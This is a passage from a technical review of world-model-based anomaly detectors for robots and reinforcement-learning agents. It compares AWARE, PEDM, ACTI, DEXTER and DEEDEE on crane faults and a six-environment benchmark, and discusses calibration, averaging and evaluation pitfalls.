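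The cameras can also misread the operator's hands, which makes it look as if the motor is not responding correctly to the command. This problem would disappear with a reinforcement learning agent, because a monitor could usually read the agent's commands directly from the software.

RWM is an example of a model that can predict well under noise and still be a poor detector. Li and colleagues added noise to observations and actions, and RWM's errors grew more slowly than those of a simpler network at every noise level. On the crane, however, the average precision of RWM's prediction error fell from 0.79 to 0.41. A forecast close to the true state can still leave a large residual if the measurement is wrong.

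The dynamics estimate's score fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.69 for AWARE with a Transformer. The estimate uses several seconds of movement, so random errors partly cancel, while a weak motor affects every step in which the motor should be moving. It worked best on motors at 75% and 50% strength, which were within the training range. It detected fewer of the motors that had stopped completely than of those at 25%, although a stopped motor is the more serious fault. The prediction error became better at detecting weak motors as their strength fell. It was also much better than the dynamics estimate at detecting knocks, which are too brief to appear as a lasting change in the dynamics.

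AWARE with a Transformer had higher average precision than RWM in all ten training runs with different random seeds, both with motion capture and with cameras. Lucky starting weights therefore do not explain the difference, but every comparison used the same 240 recordings of one crane.

### How to measure the distance from normal

The monitor combines the components of each signal into one score with the Mahalanobis distance. If $E$ is the vector of errors and the reference runs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance is

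$$M=\sqrt{(E-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(E-\mu)}$$

This distance scales each component by its normal scatter and accounts for components that usually rise and fall together. Beddow and colleagues compared it with simpler distances, averaging the results over both versions of AWARE. In each case, the monitor raised an alarm if either signal crossed its own threshold.

| Distance | Motion capture | Cameras |
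|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Euclidean, each component scaled by its normal scatter | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Scaling by the normal scatter raised average precision by 0.08 to 0.09 over the plain Euclidean distance, and including the correlations added at most 0.02. A deterministic predictor could use the same scaling, which requires only the residuals from normal runs. The test of the predicted spread already included this scaling, so its gains of 0.02 and 0.04 came from letting the spread change from moment to moment instead of keeping it fixed. The two comparisons use different combinations of signals, but they suggest that most of the benefit of scaling on this crane did not require a probabilistic model.

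How the two signals were combined mattered mainly with cameras. Adding the two Mahalanobis distances gave 0.66 instead of 0.77, probably because the noisy prediction error obscured the steadier dynamics estimate. Requiring both signals to cross their thresholds gave 0.70, since many faults affect only one of them clearly.

### Simulated experience instead of recordings

Engineers would normally train such a model on many hours of crane operation. Beddow and colleagues used domain randomisation instead, which means training in a simulator whose physical properties change at random. They varied motor strength between 50% and 150% of its calibrated value, rotor inertia between 10% and 200%, and payload mass between 0.1 and 2 kg. They also simulated sensor faults such as repeated readings, constant offsets and sudden spikes. If the ranges are wide enough, the real crane should resemble one of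 the simulated ones.

The method has been common in robot control for years. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that controllers with memory performed better under varied dynamics, presumably because recent movements reveal the current dynamics. AWARE's 64-step history has the same purpose.

This approach replaces operating time with computation and engineering work. Training took under 48 hours on one graphics processor. Simulated steps can take very little computing time. Li and colleagues report that a model-free algorithm trained on 250 million of them in 10 minutes, while their world model took 50 minutes to learn from 6 million. Engineers still have to build the simulator. For the crane, they also calibrated it with real motion-capture data and centred the random ranges on the calibrated values, so the results do not show how well AWARE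 would work if their initial guess were far off.

Randomisation covers only what the simulator can vary. *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning* (2024) lists contact effects and response delays among the differences that randomisation cannot handle, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that transfer to the real world needs to be tested directly. This limit is partly useful for a monitor, because an effect missing from training, such as a knock on the payload, should produce a large residual. However, a harmless delay in the real motors also produces one. If the delay is always present, the reference runs can account for the resulting error, but the error still adds scatter that may hide small faults.

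*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomisation made a racing controller more robust but more cautious, which limited its performance. A world model trained on very weak motors may similarly make predictions that assume weak motors, which is another reason to fix its dynamics code at the normal value.

An alternative is to correct a simulator-trained model with a small amount of real data, as *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) does for small robot cars. For anomaly detection, the real data would need to come from a healthy machine, or the model would learn the machine's faults as normal behaviour.

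### Reference runs and changing conditions

AWARE needs no examples of faults to train its networks, but it does need normal runs from the machine it will monitor. The ten reference runs define the normal averages and scatter, and engineers need further normal runs to set an alarm threshold. If they used the highest score from ten more runs as the threshold, a new normal run would have a 1 in 11 chance of a false alarm under the conformal argument. The published F1 scores, 0.87 with motion capture and 0.68 with cameras, come from thresholds chosen on labelled runs that included faults, so an operator without such examples might do worse.

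The monitor also depends on the conditions in which its reference runs took place. Beddow and colleagues warn that a harmless change, such as a mobile robot moving onto different terrain, may trigger false alarms. A working crane's payload changes often, and the dynamics estimate tracks payload mass among other properties, so a heavier container could set off an alarm just as a weak motor would. The decoder might help an operator tell the two apart, but the published tests cover only its estimates of motor strength.

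Ward and colleagues add that new operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors can also invalidate a threshold, and they recommend recalibrating during long deployments. Beddow and colleagues suggest updating the reference runs periodically, or keeping separate references for the machine and its surroundings. With periodic updates, slow motor wear could become part of the reference and go undetected, so engineers would have to inspect the crane before accepting new runs as normal.

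The researchers also excluded runs in which something blocked a camera or the payload left its view, so that the test would measure only faults in the crane. In a port, rain, glare and passing vehicles would regularly obscure the cameras' view. A check that rejects unusable images, like the one Zollicoffer and colleagues built for driving, could prevent some of the resulting false alarms, but the crane would go unmonitored until the view cleared.

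## Fifteen detectors on one benchmark, November 2026

Most of the monitors described so far were tested on different tasks, with different faults and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues ran fifteen detectors on the same recordings. The detectors included a single deterministic predictor, PEDM and ensemble disagreement, so the results are direct evidence on whether to predict one value or a distribution. They also tested their own detector, ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility), and several detectors without a world model.

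### Six environments and four faults

The test used OOD-RL-Bench, a benchmark the same researchers had released in July. The environments were the lunar lander, a two-part pendulum called Acrobot, the simulated bodies HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout. In Breakout, a fixed random projection reduced 1,600 black-or-white pixels to 128 numbers.

Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each environment and treated each policy as one independent repetition. Episodes from the same policy share its behaviour and detectors, so counting them separately would understate the uncertainty. For each policy, they recorded 30 nominal episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to measure how scores normally change during an episode, 20 to set the alarm threshold and 20 for the tests. Episodes last up to 500 steps for the lander and Acrobot and up to 1,000 in the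 other environments, and each fault begins a third of the way through.

Researchers often create faults by changing a task's physical parameters, as in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The same change may ruin one task and hardly affect another, and researchers who choose its strength after seeing the results can favour their own detector. Mittag and colleagues therefore measured each fault's effect on the recordings before they ran any detector. They rejected a fault in an environment if, for example, its effect shrank at higher settings or the simulator became unstable. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. The main results use the four faults, out of nine, that passed in all six environments. In the table, $g$ is a severity setting between 0 and 1.

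| Fault | Change after it begins |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | random noise on every component, with a standard deviation of g times the component's normal variation |
| Sensor dropout | each component reads zero with probability 0.8g at every step |
| Regime switch | all readings shift by 2g standard deviations and vary more |
| Stuck actuator | the previous action repeats with probability g, or some components of the action freeze |

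The three sensor faults alter the recording after the run, so the policy never reacts to the false readings, whereas on a real robot it would. Only the stuck actuator fault affects the simulation during the run.

This selection probably makes detection look easier than it is. Delayed observations and changes that affect only one action failed the screening in four environments each. They were also the two hardest faults when Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on the lander in July, with best AUROC values of only 0.70 and 0.64.

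### Comparing each run with a fault-free twin

For the main results, the researchers compared each score with that of a fault-free twin at the same step. This method, called matched-time evaluation, keeps a normal rise in scores during an episode from counting as detection.

Suppose a detector's normal scores over six steps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a fault may begin after the third step.

| Situation | Scores after step 3 | Scores for comparison | AUROC |
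|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, compared with earlier steps | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| No fault, compared with the twin | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 |
| Fault adds 0.5, compared with the twin | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 |
| The same fault, after subtracting each step's normal score | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The usual comparison in the first row gives a perfect result even though nothing is wrong. The twin corrects this, but the rise in normal scores still makes the fault harder to detect in the third row. The AUROC pools all the steps after the fault, so a normal score of 6 late in the episode outranks a faulty score of 4.5 just after onset. ACTI subtracts the normal score for each step partly because this removes the overlap.

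To see how much the usual comparison could mislead, Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two thirds of completely normal runs as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, separated this part significantly from the first third, so ACTI's own correction for the time step evidently does not remove the whole trend. In the July test, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 on normal runs, and PEDM, ensemble disagreement and three others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. A score can also fall during a normal run. A detector that estimates how common each state is had an AUROC of 0.38, so the usual comparison would have understated its performance.

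These trends can change a study's conclusions. In a pilot with one policy and the usual comparison, giving a detector the agent's actions seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per environment and fault-free twins, the gain was 0.010.

Matched-time evaluation needs a simulator that can replay an episode from the same seed. Even with such a simulator, the faulty run and its fault-free twin reach different states if the fault changes how the agent moves. Part of the measured difference then comes from this difference in state.

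### One predicted value against a probabilistic ensemble

The deterministic predictor is a single network, and its score is the residual, with each component scaled by its normal size. PEDM again takes the smallest error among its samples. The table shows the matched-time AUROC, averaged over the four faults and five severity levels.

| Environment | Deterministic predictor | PEDM | PEDM's lead | Ensemble disagreement |
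|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.888 | 0.885 | −0.003 | 0.829 |
| Acrobot | 0.905 | 0.904 | −0.001 | 0.823 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.951 | 0.969 | +0.018 | 0.905 |
| Ant | 0.947 | 0.961 | +0.014 | 0.912 |
| Humanoid | 0.958 | 0.981 | +0.023 | 0.909 |
| Breakout | 0.821 | 0.805 | −0.016 | 0.808 |
| Mean | 0.911 | 0.917 | +0.006 | 0.864 |

On average, PEDM is barely ahead of the deterministic predictor. The 95% intervals for the two means overlap slightly, and this comparison was not one of the three the researchers planned in advance. PEDM's leads on the three simulated bodies are more convincing because the intervals do not overlap. These leads also matter more than their size suggests, since on Humanoid PEDM ranks 1.9% of pairs of faulty and normal steps in the wrong order, compared with 4.2% for the deterministic predictor.

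PEDM's advantage over the deterministic predictor is larger for the weakest faults, where its mean AUROC is 0.827 against 0.809. At thresholds that catch 95% of faulty steps, PEDM would flag 22% of normal steps and the deterministic predictor 24%, so neither is usable at that sensitivity.

With the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, the average delay was 12.5 steps for PEDM and 11.8 for the deterministic predictor. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps, so some of the early alarms may be due to chance.

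Ensemble disagreement did worse than the deterministic predictor in every environment. The four faults are relatively favourable to it because three of them corrupt the readings. It did much worse on faults that leave each reading plausible.

### Does noise explain where PEDM leads?

Mittag and colleagues added a small amount of random noise only to the physics of HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. PEDM leads in exactly these three environments, which suggests that its predicted noise levels help. The paper does not test this explanation, and its other results suggest that noise is not the main reason for PEDM's lead.

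Seven further tests on the lander and Acrobot used faults that had passed the screening in those environments but not in all six. The physics had no added noise. The policies took random actions on 5% of steps, but both predictors receive the action, so this should not make the next observation harder to predict.

| Environment and fault | Ensemble disagreement | Deterministic predictor | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
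| Lander, readings shuffled in time | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Lander, movements enlarged | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Lander, movements gradually enlarged | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Lander, delayed readings | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Acrobot, movements enlarged | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Acrobot, movements gradually enlarged | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Acrobot, one action weakened | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

PEDM leads in all seven tests, by 0.07 on average, so it does not need noisy physics to do better. Most of these faults leave individual readings plausible and change only how one reading follows from another. A small error in the world model can hide such a fault, so PEDM may lead simply because it predicts more accurately. It has 17 times as many parameters as the deterministic predictor, and it also uses an ensemble, a predicted variance and a different score. The effects of these differences cannot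 be separated using these results.

Noise may still contribute to PEDM's lead on the simulated bodies, but if it is equally strong in every state, a deterministic predictor can allow for it with a slightly higher threshold. The three bodies also have continuous actions, more sensors and frequent contact with the ground, all of which make prediction harder. A direct test would remove the added noise from the bodies, add noise to the lander, and repeat the comparison.

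Besides its deficit on the four main faults in Breakout, PEDM trailed the deterministic predictor on four of five further faults there. Objects in the game appear and disappear abruptly, and the random projection spreads each change over all 128 components. A Gaussian probably describes such jumps poorly, and even the best random sample will be wrong in many components. The number of components cannot fully explain the deficit, because PEDM did best on Humanoid, which has 45.

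### How ACTI turns one prediction into a score

ACTI's mean AUROC was 0.958, the highest of the fifteen detectors. Its design comes from a branch of physics that compares the probability of a path with the probability of the same path in reverse. A forward network predicts the change in the observation, $s_{t+1}-s_t$, from the current observation and the action. A reverse network uses the next observation and the same action to predict the change back to the current observation.

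Both networks output a single value. To turn a residual into a likelihood, ACTI assumes that errors are Gaussian and estimates one covariance matrix for each network from normal residuals. If the forward network's residual is $e_t$ and its covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log q_f=\frac{1}{2}\,e_t^\top\Sigma^{-1}e_t+\text{constant}$$

The matrix is the same in every state, so this is a deterministic predictor with a fixed error distribution, and it does not learn how noise varies.

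ACTI subtracts the reverse log-likelihood from the forward one. A transition that is hard to predict in both directions should then have an ordinary score, and an abnormal one should stand out. The next two steps compare this difference, $i_t$, with its normal value at the same time step and average the result over the last 20 steps:

$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)},\qquad S_t=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19}z_{t-j}$$

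Here $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $i_t$ in the 20 normal episodes set aside for this purpose. ACTI takes the absolute value because a fault can raise or lower $i_t$. In a Breakout test at medium severity, the AUROC was 0.922 with the absolute value and close to chance without it.

ACTI-Forward omits the reverse network and applies the same calibration and averaging to $-\log q_f$. Its AUROC was about 0.960, not significantly different from ACTI's. It raised alarms 2.2 steps earlier than ACTI and had a slightly but significantly higher average precision. Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler detector because the comparison with time reversal brought no measurable benefit. They suggest that the calibration already removes much of the ordinary prediction difficulty, and that the two networks make similar errors because they learn from the same transitions.

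### Why calibration and averaging help

Several comparisons show how much each part of ACTI contributes. The figures for averaging and calibration come from medium-severity faults, and the others are averages over all five severity levels.

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Calibrate each time step separately | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
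| Give the networks the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Add the reverse network | −0.002, not significant | 2.2 steps longer |

Averaging over steps has by far the largest effect on AUROC. Suppose $i_t$ is Gaussian and a fault shifts it by one standard deviation. The mean of $z_t$ then rises from 0.80 to 1.17, but $z_t$ varies so much from step to step that the AUROC for a single step is only 0.64. Averaging 20 independent steps raises the AUROC to about 0.95. The measured gain is smaller because real errors are correlated.

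Calibrating each time step separately provides some of the benefit of a predicted variance. If the deterministic predictor is usually less accurate during landing, $\sigma(t)$ is larger at those steps, and a residual that would trigger an alarm in mid-flight can be treated as normal. This works only if similar situations occur at similar time steps in each episode. A warehouse robot that runs all day has no fixed step at which it reaches a rough patch of floor, so its engineers would need a predicted variance or another way to recognise the situation.

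The calibration also needs its own data. With 20 episodes and Gaussian scores, the estimated mean at each step is off by about 0.22 standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by about 16%. Averaging over neighbouring steps would reduce these errors if scores in normal episodes change smoothly over time.

The networks gained little from the action because the policies were nearly deterministic. In most states, a network can predict the action from the observation. Mittag and colleagues expect a larger gain for agents that act more randomly.

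### What the comparison with PEDM cannot show

ACTI's AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's, a statistically significant difference. This does not show that a deterministic model detects faults better, because the two detectors' scores were processed differently. The paper describes calibration at each time step and averaging over 20 steps only for ACTI and its variants. PEDM's score is the smallest error at a single step, and the only calibration described for it is the choice of an alarm threshold.

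ACTI might have no lead over PEDM without averaging. Its lead is almost the same as the 0.040 that averaging adds to its AUROC at medium severity, where it scores 0.929 without averaging. PEDM scores 0.827 on the weakest faults and 0.917 over all five severity levels, so it averages about 0.94 on the other four. Giving PEDM the same calibration and averaging would show whether ACTI still leads, and would probably improve PEDM's results.

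ACTI-Forward and the plain deterministic predictor both use one network, apparently of the same size, but ACTI-Forward's AUROC is about 0.05 higher. This gap is roughly eight times PEDM's lead over the plain predictor. In this benchmark, the treatment of the residuals mattered more than the type of model that produced them.

ACTI is also much cheaper to run than PEDM. The table gives the median over the six environments.

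| Detector | Training time | Parameters | Time per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic predictor | 3.8 seconds | 7,510 | 0.6 microseconds |
| ACTI | 7.3 seconds | 15,020 | 1.7 microseconds |
| Ensemble disagreement | 17.5 seconds | 37,550 | 2.9 microseconds |
| PEDM | 44.3 seconds | 130,360 | 222 microseconds |

PEDM probably spends most of its time drawing and comparing samples, since ensemble disagreement also runs several networks and takes only 2.9 microseconds. The researchers timed whole saved episodes and divided by the number of transitions. A live monitor receives transitions one at a time, so it may take longer on each.

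### DEXTER and DEEDEE: detectors without a world model

DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for unusual patterns in recent observations without making predictions. For each component of the observation, it takes the last ten readings and computes 794 features, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. It passes these features to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, so a shorter path through the trees gives a higher anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all components.

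Aljaafari and colleagues reduced the 794 features to two in DEEDEE (October 2025). One is the average of the ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading $x_{10}$ is to the nine before it:

$$k=c\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{w^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

The constants $c$ and $w$ control its sensitivity. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds on 45 episodes of a simulated pushing task, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

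Both detectors can find faults that one-step prediction misses, such as noise that stays the same size but becomes correlated from one step to the next. The table shows the average AUROC for Nasvytis and colleagues' tests with such noise on Cartpole and Reacher, and for Haider and colleagues' severe dynamics faults on Reacher.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise that carries over | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
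| Noise in the state that carries over | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Severe dynamics faults, Reacher | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects the change in the noise, since neither feature measures correlation over time. A short calculation suggests why. For independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the nine squared differences add up to $18\sigma^2$ on average. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.95, the latest reading is closer to the earlier ones and the sum falls to about $4\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of the ten-reading average also rises from $0.32\sigma$ to $0.92\sigma$, because the errors cancel less. A change in correlation alone therefore changes both features.

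These results compare steps after a fault with earlier steps of the same run, so they may partly reflect changes that normally occur during an episode. On Cartpole and Reacher, DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.74 for minor dynamics faults and 0.65 for severe ones. For four of five faults on Reacher, DEEDEE's published AUROC was the same for the minor and severe versions. A stronger fault should normally be easier to detect, so either the scores partly reflect time within the episode or the tables contain errors.

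OOD-RL-Bench includes a matched-time test of DEXTER but not of DEEDEE. DEXTER's mean AUROC was 0.905, close to the deterministic predictor's 0.911. It did better than PEDM on the lander and in Breakout but much worse on Acrobot, where it scored 0.832 against PEDM's 0.904. A simpler detector that uses averages, spreads and successive differences of recent readings reached 0.898. So detectors without a world model are competitive on these four faults, most of which visibly distort the readings.

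They are weaker when the readings look normal but do not fit the action. When the lander's readings were delayed, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the deterministic predictor and 0.73 for PEDM. DEXTER also took a median of 18 milliseconds per transition, too slow for a robot that takes 100 steps a second. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining DEXTER and PEDM, because DEXTER is better at finding slow patterns and PEDM is better at sudden, severe changes.

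### Unfamiliar but predictable behaviour

A delivery robot that drives smoothly to the wrong building causes no unusual prediction errors. To catch such behaviour, Mittag and colleagues tested an occupancy score, which measures the Mahalanobis distance of the current observation and action from their average in normal operation.

The occupancy score reached a mean AUROC of 0.862, ranging from 0.683 on the lander to 0.936 on Humanoid. Combining it with ACTI brought no overall gain and delayed alarms by 4.7 steps, although it raised the AUROC on Acrobot from 0.951 to 0.966.

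The benchmark is not a good test of the idea because none of its faults changes the policy's goal. They affect sensors, actuators or dynamics, and most cause prediction errors that ACTI can detect on its own. An agent that pursued a different goal with working sensors and normal physics would be a better test.

The occupancy score also describes normal behaviour rather crudely. Suppose the angle and speed of a robot's leg trace a circle during each stride. The occupancy score is zero at the centre of the circle, where the average lies, even though that combination of angle and speed never occurs in normal walking. A score based on the distance to the nearest normal examples would avoid this problem but would need enough recordings to cover the whole range of normal behaviour.
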